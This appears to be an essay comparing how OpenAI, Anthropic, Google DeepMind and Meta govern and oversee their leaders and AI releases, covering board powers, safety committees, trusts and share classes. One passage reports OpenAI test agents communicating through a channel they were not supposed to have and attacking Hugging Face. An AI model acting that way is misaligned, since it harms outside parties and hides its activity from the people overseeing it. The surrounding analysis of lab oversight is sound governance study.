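The former directors put more weight on the mission. One said their goal was to "strengthen OpenAI and make it more able to achieve its mission". In testimony for Musk's lawsuit in 2026, Toner and McCauley described their lack of trust in Altman, and McCauley spoke of a "culture of lying". McCauley also testified that he had been dishonest about the launch of the GPT-4 Turbo model. Musk's lawyer alleged that Altman had released it without a safety review and falsely told others that it didn't need one. Schizer, asked to assume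 this was true, said that a board could not accept such conduct. The jury did not rule on the allegation. When the lawyer told Altman that people he had done business with had called him deceptive and a liar, he answered, "I have heard people say that," according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*.

WilmerHale and the former directors disagree about the board's motive, but trust and safety are hard to separate here. If a chief executive misleads the board about a safety review, the directors have reason to distrust him and can no longer judge the risk, even if they have no particular fear about the model.

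### Legal power and usable power

The directors' authority proved weaker than four pressures on the company:

- **Staff equity.** Employees' wealth depended on OpenAI's commercial success, which many of them associated with Altman. An employee's equity would also be worth much less once most colleagues had gone, so each signature on the letter gave the next person more reason to sign.
- **A rival employer.** Microsoft's offer meant that staff could leave together and carry on with similar work under the same leader. Without it, several hundred people would have had to find jobs separately or raise money for a new company.
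- **Dependence on one investor.** Microsoft supplied both money and computing power. The nonprofit could refuse Microsoft a vote, but it couldn't easily run the business without Microsoft's cooperation.
- **The board's silence.** The directors asked employees to accept the sudden removal of a leader they knew, on the word of people most of them didn't know, for a reason that fitted into one phrase.

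One episode cannot show which of these factors mattered most. The board's silence was the easiest to avoid, and the directors might have kept some of the staff with a fuller explanation. But Microsoft's offer would still have been open, and the employees would still have had money at stake.

All four were outside OpenAI's formal structure, which was designed mostly to guard against investors who might vote or sue. A lab that wants its board to be able to dismiss a leader would therefore have to examine its computing contracts and how it pays its staff, as well as its charter.

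### What a fixed term would have changed

Altman became chief executive in 2019, so a four-year term would have ended in 2023. The board could have warned Microsoft months ahead, found a permanent successor, and then let the term expire, which would have spared the company two interim chief executives in five days.

A fixed term would have changed the voting too. With six directors, dismissing Altman took four votes. Renewing his term would also have taken four, so the three outside directors could have ended his tenure without Sutskever. This assumes that Altman could vote on his own renewal. If he had to abstain, three of the other five votes would have been enough to renew his term or end it.

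A fixed term would have helped with the board's silence and the suddenness of its decision. It would not have changed staff equity, Microsoft's ability to hire OpenAI's staff, or OpenAI's need for Microsoft's computers. A published end date also gives the leader's supporters time to prepare. Investors could make their next funding round conditional on renewal, and employees could write their letter six months before the term ended. Directors who expected this might renew the leader's term to avoid a fight.

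The length of the term also matters. If Altman had been serving a five-year term from 2019, the board would still have had to choose in November 2023 between removing him early and keeping a chief executive it no longer trusted until 2024. A term limit that the directors could not waive would protect them better than a renewable term, because lobbying them to keep him would be pointless. People would instead lobby whoever could amend the limit.

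### The settlement of October 2025

OpenAI later proposed a restructuring that would have ended the nonprofit's oversight of the business. The attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise charities, pressed it to change the plan. In October 2025 the business became a public benefit corporation, and the nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, kept control of it and held a 26% stake.

The terms are in the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) and a parallel set of commitments, summarised in the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). They confirm that the Foundation controls who sits on the company's board, and require those directors to consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests, on safety and security. In its *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025), Not For Private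 Gain, a campaign critical of the nonprofit, still considered the outcome contrary to OpenAI's charitable purpose, but called it "a substantial improvement" on the first proposal.

The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee has the power to stop a release. OpenAI created the committee in May 2024, soon after Sutskever and the safety researcher Jan Leike had left, initially to make recommendations. Fortune (2024) reported that Altman was a member. That September, he left the committee and the nonprofit's board gave it wider authority. Under the 2025 agreement, it can require safety measures "up to and including halting the release of models", even when a model meets OpenAI's own risk thresholds.

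| Decision | Who makes it | Who can overrule it |
|---|---|---|
| Release a model | Altman or someone he designates, after advice from the internal Safety Advisory Group | The Safety and Security Committee |
| Train a model or use it internally | Management | Probably the committee, though the explicit power to halt covers only releases |
| Dismiss the chief executive | The company's board | The Foundation, by replacing that board |
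| Reduce the Foundation's right to appoint directors | The company, with the Foundation's written consent | Nobody automatically, but California's attorney general gets at least 21 days' notice |

The second row matters most if labs keep their strongest models for internal use. The committee oversees safety practices in "model development and deployment", and a contract gives it an "effective approval right" over the company's safety and security actions. That authority could cover a training run, but OpenAI has not published the contract or explained what counts as a safety and security decision, so outsiders can't tell whether the committee could order a run to stop.

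The release procedure doesn't reflect the settlement either. The Preparedness Framework, which gives the chief executive the release decision, dates from April 2025. Not For Private Gain points out that the framework doesn't mention the committee's power to stop a deployment. In May 2026 OpenAI published a second, narrower document to comply with California's SB-53. That document mostly covers models released outside the company.

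### Who sits on both boards

Until September 2026, Zico Kolter, a machine learning professor who chairs the safety committee, was the only Foundation director who did not also sit on the company's board. The settlement bars the committee's chair from being a company director, but lets the chair attend all the company's board and committee meetings and see everything its directors regularly receive. This access makes Kolter better informed than most outside overseers, though he still depends on managers to tell the board what is going on.

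The settlement also required at least one more Foundation-only director within a year. In September 2026 the Foundation appointed Paul Christiano, who will sit on the safety committee and attend the company's board meetings as a non-voting observer. He led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and also advises the US government's AI testing centre, where he will recuse himself from OpenAI matters and all model evaluations, according to the OpenAI Foundation. Christiano has said that the AI industry, including OpenAI, is not on course to reduce the risk of losing control to an acceptable level, Jordan News reported in *OpenAI Appoints AI Safety Researcher Paul Christiano to Its Board*. Given that public position, he is unlikely to approve releases out of habit.

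Still, Kolter and Christiano are a minority on the Foundation's board. The other directors have duties to both organisations, and the settlement's main remedy is annual training on how to tell those duties apart. Not For Private Gain adds that the two directors who joined both boards in July 2026, David Vélez and Robin Vince, run companies that are significant customers of OpenAI. The company's board decides which of its own directors count as independent.

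Neither settlement sets a term for the chief executive, the directors or the members of the safety committee, and the published commitments do not restrict removal to stated causes. The Foundation's board could apparently replace Kolter as chair with another director who sits only on that board, although it would have to notify California's attorney general before materially changing the committee's authority. The committee's independence therefore depends heavily on the goodwill of directors who also sit on the company's board. Long, staggered terms for committee members, with removal only for cause, would protect them from those directors more directly than a fixed term for Altman would.

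Fried doubts the settlement for the opposite reason. He argues that the Foundation's directors are no more constrained than the directors of 2023 were, and could again harm investors if less agreeable people took their seats. He also told Gioino that Altman had chosen the current board. That is a slight overstatement, since D'Angelo voted to dismiss Altman and stayed on the board after Altman returned. But both worries can be justified, because the Foundation has sweeping legal powers and, for now, most of the people who hold them also help to run the business.

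### Whether the committee has stopped anything

Kolter testified in May 2026 that the committee had "formally requested a delay of models" on two occasions. He said it had also asked for more information before its final review many other times, which had also delayed a release. He reported no resistance from the company. The committee has therefore used its authority and the company has complied, but no one can show the same for most of the designs in the previous section.

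But OpenAI has not disclosed which models the committee delayed, for how long or why. A delay that both sides accept is a weaker test of the committee's authority than an order to abandon a finished product, and there is no public record of the committee giving such an order.

OpenAI slowed down several times later that year, but the announcements don't show that the committee was responsible. In early August the company said it could not rule out "critical" hacking abilities in Astra, a forthcoming model, and paused internal activities that did not meet stricter security rules, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* announced a wider slowdown. Altman explained that the company had always promised to act if capabilities were "outstripping the pace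 of safety and alignment", quoted in Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

The slowdown was short. OpenAI restarted its largest training run on 28 August and released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, 16 days after the announcement. GPT-6 Astra was the first model to reach the Critical level for cybersecurity under the Preparedness Framework, and OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) described much stronger protections against harmful use. Later that month the company decided not to release its successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it "didn't quite meet the bar", according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. Outsiders cannot tell whether managers made all these decisions on their own or under pressure from the committee.

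The most serious known incident happened before any release. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while they were still being tested. About 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through a channel they were not supposed to have, and around 700 took part in the attack. On 27 June, OpenAI's staff had linked suspicious activity to the test but advised that stopping it "was not required". They resumed testing on 7 July, three days after the agents had crashed an internal server.

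It isn't public whether anyone told the safety committee about the earlier warning signs. The committee's members are part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no evidence that it has its own staff. It is now overseeing the company's investigation, but a power to halt releases would have helped little during the attack, when the decision was whether to end a test. To intervene in time, the committee would have needed someone inside the lab who could report to it directly and had authority to stop the agents.

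### Musk's lawsuit and the planned listing

Musk, who had helped fund the original nonprofit, sued Altman and OpenAI in 2024, accusing them of abandoning the nonprofit's mission. He wanted tens of billions of dollars in damages and a reversal of the 2025 restructuring. He also wanted the court to remove Brockman, along with Altman, whom the board had dismissed but failed to keep out. OpenAI replied that Musk was trying to damage a competitor to his own AI company.

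In May 2026 a nine-member jury took less than two hours to reject Musk's claims unanimously. Fortune (2026) reported that the jury found he had missed the three-year deadline for suing, so it did not decide whether OpenAI had betrayed its charitable purpose. It also did not decide whether Microsoft had assisted in any betrayal, according to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*. The jury's finding was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted it and said she had been ready to dismiss the case on the spot. Musk said he would appeal.

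The verdict did not change the settlement or Altman's job, and it removed an obstacle to selling shares to the public. It set no precedent on when a lab that belongs to a charity has strayed too far from its mission. The trial helped oversight mainly by producing evidence, including Kolter's account of the two delays.

CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO* put OpenAI's value at $852 billion. The plans to list the company have not changed its governance so far either. OpenAI will generally need the Foundation's written approval to create new shares that can vote on directors. That protects the Foundation only as long as its directors want to keep control, and most of them also sit on the board that would arrange the sale. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to confirm that both the Foundation's powers and the committee's contract would survive a listing.

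Fried would not be surprised if OpenAI went back to the attorneys general for looser terms should investors object to the structure. California would have a say, because its agreement can end only with both sides' written consent. But a future attorney general might care less about AI risk than the one who signed the agreement, or might face pressure not to endanger a very large employer.

### Whether a company's board can contain catastrophic risk

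Soon after Altman's return, the Harvard law professor Roberto Tallarita argued that corporate governance could not handle catastrophic risk from AI. If a system became uncontrollable, he said, a board that cared about safety would be too late to "pull the plug". He added that no corporate planner had found a reliable way to contain the profit motive, and that directors who were merely independent might have no strong reason to pursue a social goal. According to Board Agenda, he concluded that only governments could handle the risk in the long run.

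Tallarita also thought that AI boards needed more "cognitive distance", meaning a difference between how developers and outsiders see the risks. The old board may have had too little because it contained so many AI experts, and the new one may have too little because it resembles an ordinary company's board. Christiano doesn't fit this idea well, because he is as much an insider as anyone in the field yet disagrees sharply with the industry about the danger.

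The best reply starts from Tallarita's concession that good corporate governance can help during a transitional phase. If the most dangerous systems arrive within a few years, that phase may be the one that matters. A board can delay a release immediately, while a legislature may take years to pass a law. The need to stop a dangerous model early is also an argument for giving the committee power over training and testing, before the model is ready for release. But governments still have to back such a board. At OpenAI, two attorneys general had to step in to preserve the nonprofit's control, and nobody has forced Meta or SpaceX to accept anything similar.

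Even a board whose members mean well might weaken through "amoral drift," a phrase the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales coined for the way public companies shed their social commitments. Suppose a bidder offers a shareholder $500 above the market price for her shares, but plans to use the company to do harm she would pay $10,000 to prevent. If the decision were hers alone, she would refuse. But if her shares have one chance in 100,000 of deciding the outcome, she may feel responsible for only ten cents' worth of the harm, and she sells. Directors who foresee this make the harmful but profitable choice themselves, to keep the bidder away.

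*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* argues that the pressure for profit in AI labs comes less from shareholders than from "superstakeholders", the employees and technology companies that hold a large stake in future profits and that a lab cannot easily replace. The events of November 2023 fit this argument well, since the staff and Microsoft reversed the board's decision even though neither had a vote. The 2025 settlement doesn't answer the argument, because its rule about putting the mission first binds directors but leaves employees and suppliers free to push for profit.

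The chapter cites somewhat encouraging research on companies owned by foundations, which are common in parts of Europe. It found that these companies can do well commercially and keep to their purpose, especially when the foundation's directors stay separate from the company's managers and think of themselves as its owners. OpenAI has the ownership structure but little of the separation, so the obvious change to try is a Foundation board with mostly different members from the company's board. But the European companies seldom depend on a few hundred researchers whom any competitor would hire immediately, so their success is only a limited guide to OpenAI's prospects.

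Superstakeholders can also push for caution, as lab employees did when they signed the July 2026 statement on slowing AI development. OpenAI's staff wanted Altman back in 2023, but more of them might side with a future board that dismissed a chief executive for taking too much risk and explained why. Their equity would still give them a reason not to, and Caputo's idea of funding safety work independently of the company's growth would remove that reason for only a small part of the staff.

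## Anthropic: trustees with short terms and founders with lasting votes

The OpenAI Foundation can replace every director of the company it oversees. Anthropic splits that power between its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects four of the company's seven directors, and its seven founders, who have enough votes to choose the other three. No rule limits how long a trustee or a founder can serve, but trustees need a new term every year, while the founders' votes could last for decades.

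### How the trust got its majority

Anthropic's first investment documents, in 2021, provided for a "Long-Term Benefit Committee" that would start electing directors in 2023. In the meantime, Anthropic designed a stronger version, a trust, and asked lawyers and academics to look for ways around it. When Anthropic closed a later funding round in 2023, it created a class of stock, Class T, for the trust. The trust's share of the board would grow as time passed and the company raised money, reaching a majority within four years at the latest.

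The company argued that a young firm often works best with few people to consult, and that checks matter more once its products have large effects on society. It did not expect the trust to intervene in ordinary commercial decisions. The trust was meant to ensure, for example, that leaders had a reason to test new models carefully for catastrophic risks and did not put being first to market above everything else. Anthropic called the arrangement an experiment and said it was not yet ready to hold it up as an example.

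The trust has had the right to elect four directors since February 2026, according to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026). Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, joined the board in April, and the software executive Jay Kreps left in May. Kreps's seat was still empty on 7 October, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a pseudonymous post on the forum LessWrong. The trust therefore had four directors in place, and with them a majority of the board, for little more than a month between February and October.

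The empty seat mattered because the charter then in force let the chief executive, Dario Amodei, break a tied board vote unless he had a conflict of interest. The board had three directors from the trust and three from the stockholders, so he could decide the outcome when the two groups split. The trustees, who were supposed to oversee him, left him with this casting vote for at least four months.

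Zinner adds that filling one of the trust's four seats requires additional approval. The trust can therefore be sure of filling only three of the seven seats by itself, one short of a majority.

### Trustees who choose each other

Anthropic's board picked the first five trustees: Jason Matheny of the RAND Corporation, a think tank; Kanika Bahl of the charity Evidence Action; Neil "Buddy" Shah of the Clinton Health Access Initiative; Zach Robinson of the charity Effective Ventures; and Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who has since joined the OpenAI Foundation's board. By April 2025 only Shah, Bahl and Robinson remained, according to Cliffipedia, a copy of Wikipedia.

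Only Shah was left of the original five trustees when Anthropic filed its prospectus in October 2026, and one of the five seats was empty. Lichtenberg names the other three trustees at the time as Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank, Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve, and the Harvard physicist Christopher Stubbs. Bernanke had joined in June and Stubbs in October.

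The sitting trustees fill seats by majority vote for one-year terms, which they can renew without limit. They must notify the nominating committee of Anthropic's board before they appoint someone. That committee includes Daniela Amodei, a founder, Anthropic's president and Dario Amodei's sister, according to a Reuters report carried in KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*. A founder can therefore learn who may become a trustee in time to object, though the notice requirement doesn't give her a veto.

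Annual terms make a trustee easy to drop, since the others can let a colleague's term run out. A trustee who wants to confront the founders therefore has to keep the support of colleagues who may prefer to avoid conflict. The trust's small size makes this worse, because when it had three members, any two of them could have chosen everyone else. Bernanke's seat lapses every 12 months, while governors of the Federal Reserve, which he used to chair, serve for 14 years.

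On the other hand, the founders have no vote on who becomes a trustee, and the trustees have no money at stake in the company. There is no public sign that the founders have pushed anyone out. The more visible change is in expertise. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI who read the prospectus closely, concluded that the trust "continues to look like a good governance body, not an AI safety body" (Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*). That seems fair, since nobody now on the trust has Christiano's background, and the board's safety and risk committee consists of Narasimhan and Chris Liddell, a former Trump White House official. They may be good at noticing when a manager is evading a question, but they will need someone else to tell them which questions to ask about a model.

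Outsiders know the trust mainly through the powers the company's charter gives it. The trust's own rules are in an agreement that it doesn't have to file. A second private contract, the Voting Agreement, might constrain how the trust picks directors, loops suspects. On 22 October 2026, four days before the company filed its prospectus, a Wall Street Journal article, published in German as Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), still described the trust's rules as undisclosed. Those rules would have to cover how a trustee can be removed mid-term, so investors and the public could not check the trust's independence on the removal test.

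### Five classes of shares

Anthropic's prospectus set out five classes of stock, and only two of them have any claim on profits.

| Class | Who holds it | What it votes on | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, and the founders as individuals | General matters, with one vote per share and 49.9% of the total between them | Yes |
| N | Mostly business partners, including Amazon and Google | Nothing, except where the law requires a vote | Yes |
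| T | The trust (one share) | Electing and removing four of the seven directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters | No |
| F | A company owned by the seven founders (one share) | General matters, including the other three directors, with 50.1% of the total | No |

Zinner reports that after the listing, Amazon held 14.6% of the stock and Google 13.4%, but neither had a general vote. Buyers of Class A shares get a vote, but Lichtenberg quotes the prospectus as warning that they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of a stockholder vote.

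The listing also changed who elects one of the directors. In 2023 Anthropic created a board seat for its investors to fill, so that their views would have direct representation "into the future". Preferred stockholders still elected that director in October 2026. Since the listing, the general vote has filled all three of the seats that the trust doesn't, so the founders now choose the director whom investors had chosen for about three years.

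The founders' votes do not depend on their wealth. Dario Amodei owned only about 2% of the company in August, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power For Founders Ahead of IPO* (2026). All seven founders have pledged to give away 80% of their equity, which would not affect Class F. Selling new shares to the public would not reduce the 50.1% either. A founder may even keep the ordinary votes on shares given away. Amodei votes the shares held by two charities, according to documents filed with the prospectus and described in Rijo's *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (2026).

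For now, the founders' own Class A shares add to their majority. Each founder holds about 240 million, and Amazon, Google and Anthropic's charitable fund hold roughly a third of all the stock as Class N shares. So by a rough count, the seven founders have about 57% of the general vote.

### When the founders' share ends

Class F has no expiry date. It disappears if, for 90 days, fewer than three of the seven founders belong to their holding company, Founder LLC. Five founders would have to leave first. If any three stayed for 30 years, the share would last until 2056.

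The members decide by majority how to cast the Class F votes. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) explains that if the continuing founders cannot reach a majority, the Class F votes generally follow the Class A vote. So if Class A holders split 60 to 40 on a proposal, Class F splits the same way. The rule prevents a disagreement among the founders from paralysing the company, and it gives outside shareholders real influence until the founders agree.

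It also means founders who stay gain power as others leave. While all seven are members, four have to agree. If only three remained, two could direct 50.1% of the votes in a company worth more than a trillion dollars. The Amodei siblings need two allies today and would need none if both were among the last three.

Once Class F is gone, Anthropic's board will divide into three groups of similar size whose members serve staggered three-year terms, KSL reports. The trust would keep its share and its four seats. Public companies once widely used staggered boards to fend off hostile bidders, but large American companies now mostly elect all their directors every year. It's odd that Anthropic will give directors longer and more secure terms only after the founders have gone. That security would be more useful to directors now, when they might displease founders who hold a majority of the votes.

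### If the trust's directors wanted a new chief executive

The board appoints the chief executive. If all seven seats were filled, the trust's four directors could remove Dario Amodei by voting together, even if the other three opposed it. The founders could not reverse the decision through Class F, since only the trust can remove the directors it elects. At Meta, by contrast, Zuckerberg could remove directors who voted him out.

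An empty seat could change the result, because with three directors on each side the motion would fall short of a majority. Under the charter in force before the listing, Amodei could not have broken that tie, because he would have had a conflict of interest. If the conflict also barred him from voting, the trust's directors would win by three to two. His job might therefore depend on how quickly the trustees filled a vacancy and whether the company's lawyers thought his conflict barred him from voting.

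The trustees could also replace directors who hesitated. They could not give the order themselves, because the prospectus denies the trust any authority over daily management or strategy, as Popular AI notes. They would have to find and appoint directors who agreed with them, a slow process that everyone would notice before it was finished.

Even after losing the CEO job, Amodei could stay on the board, since the founders control the election to his seat. His successor would have to work with a predecessor who was still a director and still helped to direct most of the general votes. The trust's directors would also face the pressures that defeated OpenAI's board in 2023, because Anthropic's founders include several of its leading researchers, who could leave together and take staff with them. If five of the seven founders also left Founder LLC, Class F would lapse after 90 days, and the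 trust would have won control of a company that had lost many of its people.

The trust's directors also might not hear about a dangerous model in time. Frazier, the law lecturer, told Stokel-Walker that he had found no explicit rule sending such decisions to the board, which may be the biggest gap in the structure. The trust gets advance notice of certain major steps, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else, but a lab can do a great deal with a model without transferring it. OpenAI's safety committee has a weaker claim to independence than Anthropic's trust but clearer power to stop a release.

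### If the founders wanted to remove the trust

The opposite case is more complicated because the most important route is through employees. The table combines rules from before and after the listing.

| Route | Who would have to agree | Who would probably win |
|---|---|---|
| A general stockholder vote | The founders alone, with 50.1% | The trust, because Class F carries no vote on the trust's four directors |
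| Converting the trust's share into ordinary stock, under the charter of September 2026 | Supermajorities of several share classes, and the trust | The trust, if the trustees refused |
| The "failsafe" that Anthropic announced in 2023 | A large supermajority of stockholders, without the trustees | The founders, if enough investors joined them |
| Founders and employees acting together | The holders of Class F and Class E | The founders, on Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus |

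Anthropic built the failsafe because it doubted that it would get an experimental design right the first time. The required supermajority was to rise as the trust gained power. *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* quotes thresholds from an earlier charter that appear to belong to this mechanism. One option was 85% of all general votes, excluding the trust's. The other required separate approvals from the founders' stock, at least half of the earliest preferred stock, and 75% of the votes of the other preferred stock. The charter of September 2026 no longer let stockholders override the trust, so loops presumes that the power to dissolve it had moved into the private trust agreement.

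If the threshold were still 85% of general votes, the founders could reach it only by adding about 70% of the Class A votes to their own 50.1%. Outside investors acting without the founders could never get more than 49.9%. Class F would then protect the trust from outside investors acting alone, but not from an alliance between them and the founders.

This bears on the criticism by Jesse Fried and his co-author Reiter that investors can remove "mission guardians" such as the trustees. Guardians may hesitate to cost investors money if investors can remove them. But Fried also complained that OpenAI's guardians answer to nobody, and by that standard some way of removing them is a safeguard. For anyone worried mainly about catastrophic risk, Anthropic's founders are now a greater danger than its investors, because no general stockholder vote can succeed against the founders while they agree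 with one another.

The employees' shares are the newest part of the design. The company planned them as tie-breakers on some corporate issues, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026). Mowshowitz concludes that the founders will largely run Anthropic indefinitely, and that they and the employees can together overrule the trust. If so, the trust's survival could depend on employees whose savings are mostly in Anthropic stock and whose managers report to the founders. In 2023, nearly all of OpenAI's staff sided with their chief executive, even though they had no formal vote.

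Employees could also be the trust's best protection. The founders would have to win a vote among them, and Axios reports that many of them doubt the company's strongest models are safe to release. Staff with those doubts would have good reason to keep the trust. The result would depend heavily on what the founders told employees, and on whether the trustees, who have no obvious way to reach employees, could make their own case.

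### Protection from shareholders but not from suppliers

Anthropic's argument for founder votes starts from harms to people who have no dealings with the company and, unlike stockholders, cannot elect, remove or sue its directors. In its prospectus, the company calls the founders "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission", according to a Reuters report reprinted in Ya Libnan's *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* (2026). The extra votes were meant to shield the founders from outside shareholders, according to The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO*.

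The concern is reasonable. Anthropic will probably spend its first years on the stock market asking investors for patience while it burns billions of dollars, according to The Irish Times' *After Anthropic’s public debut, will questions be asked about its unique structure?* (2026). Without Class F, impatient shareholders could elect three directors and pass resolutions against delaying a product. They might also gather enough votes to dismantle the trust.

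But the trust already chose most of the board, so the founders needed much less voting power than they took. A share that could only block changes to the trust would have stopped investors from altering it just as well. Class F also lets the founders elect themselves to the board year after year and decide almost everything else that stockholders vote on. Those powers protect the mission only if the founders keep judging well what it requires, and nobody outside the group can test whether they do.

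Share classes don't protect against creditors and suppliers, either. Anthropic has about $900 billion of commitments, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, with $70.7 billion due within a year of September 2026. Its chip supplier Broadcom offers to lend it money for equipment rent at 9% compound interest, and bought about $1 billion of its stock at the listing. As of October, Google could tie $30 billion of funding to revenue targets. Zinner rightly says that such rights don't show that any supplier has used them to press the company. Still, a chief executive who wanted to hold back a profitable model for six months would have to consider those payments, and so would the trust's directors.

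### The Defense Department dispute

In February 2026 Anthropic refused to let the US Defense Department use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. Defence secretary Pete Hegseth sanctioned the company under two supply-chain laws, as *Anthropic Confidentially Files for What Could Be the Largest IPO Ever* recounts. On 27 August a federal court in northern California ruled that the supply-chain designation was unlawful retaliation, according to *Anthropic IPO Preview*.

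Amodei's conviction may have done more than any feature of the company's legal form. The timing supports this. The trust was only just gaining the right to a majority and had not yet filled all four of its seats, and the founders did not get extra votes until the listing. Public benefit status allowed the directors to put principle ahead of a customer, but directors of an ordinary company also have wide freedom to turn down a contract. The board could presumably have overruled Amodei, but there is no public sign that it tried.

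The legal form may still have helped in less visible ways. Investors who had bought into a company with a trust and a public purpose had less cause to complain when it acted on that purpose, and some employees had probably joined because of it. Anthropic held out for six months out of conviction, but it needed an independent court to rule against the government before it won.

This dispute is an awkward case for term limits. A five-year term that began when Anthropic started in 2021 would have ended in 2026, so the department could have waited for Amodei to leave or made clear to the board what sort of successor it wanted. A clause letting the board extend a term once, by six months, would have covered almost all of the dispute. The trust's directors would need to control that extension, because otherwise a chief executive could start a dispute to stay in office.

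One principled stand is also weak evidence of how a leader will handle other dangers. Anthropic has been less willing to act alone in slowing the development of new models than in refusing a use of existing ones. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as saying that the company will slow down only if the whole industry does. He also reads it as saying that the company's central plan is to use AI to build better AI, and that it expects to lose to its rivals if that plan fails. Amodei may believe in the plan as firmly as he believed in the limits on weapons, and the founders' votes will protect it just as well even if it is a mistake.

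A term limit would therefore be a gamble on the successor, and Anthropic is better placed than most labs to take it, because directors whom the founders did not choose could appoint the next chief executive. The limit would also make a seat on the trust more valuable, because anyone who wanted to pick that successor would need the support of three of the five trustees. All five trustees' terms expire within a year, so Anthropic should lengthen and stagger them before it limits Amodei's.

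## Google DeepMind and Meta: independent boards under founder control

At OpenAI and Anthropic, a separate body chooses most or all of the directors who could dismiss the chief executive. No such body exists at Google DeepMind or Meta, because the founders of Alphabet and Meta control the shareholder votes. An overseer at either company has only the powers the founders agree to give it. Both companies have set up boards with independent members anyway, and Meta's has issued binding rulings for almost six years.

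### DeepMind's failed bid for independence

Google bought DeepMind in January 2014. Press reports put the price between $400 million and $650 million, and said that Google had promised to create an ethics board for the lab's technology. Neither company announced the board's members in the years that followed.

DeepMind's founders then spent years negotiating for a separate legal structure with independent directors. Singh (2021) writes in *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?* that the options included a partial spin-out and a legal form used by nonprofit groups. According to The Verge Today, the founders argued that no single company should control AI as powerful as what they were working on. Google turned them down, and in late April 2021 DeepMind told its staff that the talks were over. An ethics board made up mostly of Google executives would review its work instead.

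Both accounts retell the same *Wall Street Journal* story by Parmy Olson, so they don't corroborate each other. That story relied on unnamed people familiar with the talks. Sebastian Mallaby's later biography of Demis Hassabis draws on more than thirty hours of conversation with him, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Sebastian Mallaby’s New CFR Book Details the Rise of DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis*. The biography is therefore closer to the events, but it mostly reflects Hassabis's side. No draft of the proposed structure appears to be public, so outsiders can't tell whether the independent directors could have stopped a project or replaced Hassabis, or whether the plan would mainly have moved control from Alphabet to DeepMind's founders.

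DeepMind's founders were in a weak position because they had already sold the company and Google was covering its large losses. They could threaten to resign, but they had no votes to force Google to accept their demands. Anthropic's founders, by contrast, wrote a future oversight committee into their first investment documents, when investors could still refuse the terms.

Google DeepMind now relies on internal committees. Its Responsibility and Safety Council recommends whether a model's development or release should go ahead, and a second council deals with extreme risks from future systems. *How to design an AI ethics board* (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier) credits an earlier internal committee with a key role in the release of AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes. But senior managers can overrule an internal committee, change its members or close it.

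### Reviewers with full access

DeepMind also tried outside scrutiny on a smaller scale, and this attempt is much better documented publicly. In February 2016 it launched DeepMind Health, whose main product, Streams, was an app that alerted hospital staff to signs of acute kidney injury. The unit recruited nine unpaid reviewers, including Richard Horton, the editor of *The Lancet*, and the panel's chair, Julian Huppert, a former member of Parliament.

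The reviewers signed no non-disclosure agreements. According to their second annual report (DeepMind Health Independent Review Panel, 2018), they could hire their own experts at the company's expense, and the company's only condition was that they publish a report each year. Quartz reported in *Even the experts probing DeepMind aren't clear how it uses health data* that DeepMind budgeted £50,000 for their first year of work and that they overspent by £9,315. Hetan Shah, who then ran the Royal Statistical Society, told the Science Media Centre that other companies handling sensitive data should do the same.

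The panel's first report came out in July 2017, during a dispute over patient records. The Royal Free, a London hospital trust, had given DeepMind data on 1.6 million patients without their consent. The day before the report came out, the UK's Information Commissioner ruled that the trust had broken data protection law. The panel had commissioned its own legal opinion, which concluded that DeepMind had only processed the data on the hospital's behalf. The privacy campaigners medConfidential thought this gave the company an excuse. The criticism seems a little harsh, since the Commissioner took the same view of DeepMind's legal role, but it was awkward that a panel DeepMind had picked reached a conclusion that suited the company so well.

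The company did act on much of what the reviewers told it. It dealt with some minor security weaknesses their consultants had found, published its contracts with new hospitals, and greatly expanded its work with patients. The reviewers wrote 12 principles for their second report, in June 2018, and DeepMind Health agreed to let the reviewers judge it against those principles every year.

In that report, the reviewers also asked whether Alphabet could order DeepMind Health to do something it had promised not to do, and how much a new chief executive could undo if the unit's managers left. They asked the company to find ways to make its voluntary promises survive a change of leader or a decision by its owners. Any lab that adopts fixed terms faces the same problem. A chief executive's personal promises lapse when the term ends, so such a lab has more need to put its safety commitments somewhere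 a successor can't easily change them.

In *DeepMind Health Response to Independent Reviewers' Report 2018*, King (2018) welcomed the panel's "robust challenges". Five months later, *Scaling Streams with Google* (Hassabis, Suleyman and King, 2018) announced that the Streams team would move to Google. It promised that hospitals would keep control of patient data but did not mention the reviewers. Research Professional News reported that the panel would close. According to Silicon UK's *Google To Take Over Controversial NHS App*, DeepMind said this was because the panel focused too much on the UK and was "unlikely to be the right structure" for an international business. Medical Device Network reported that Google had no plans to set up a similar panel or to go on publishing the hospital contracts.

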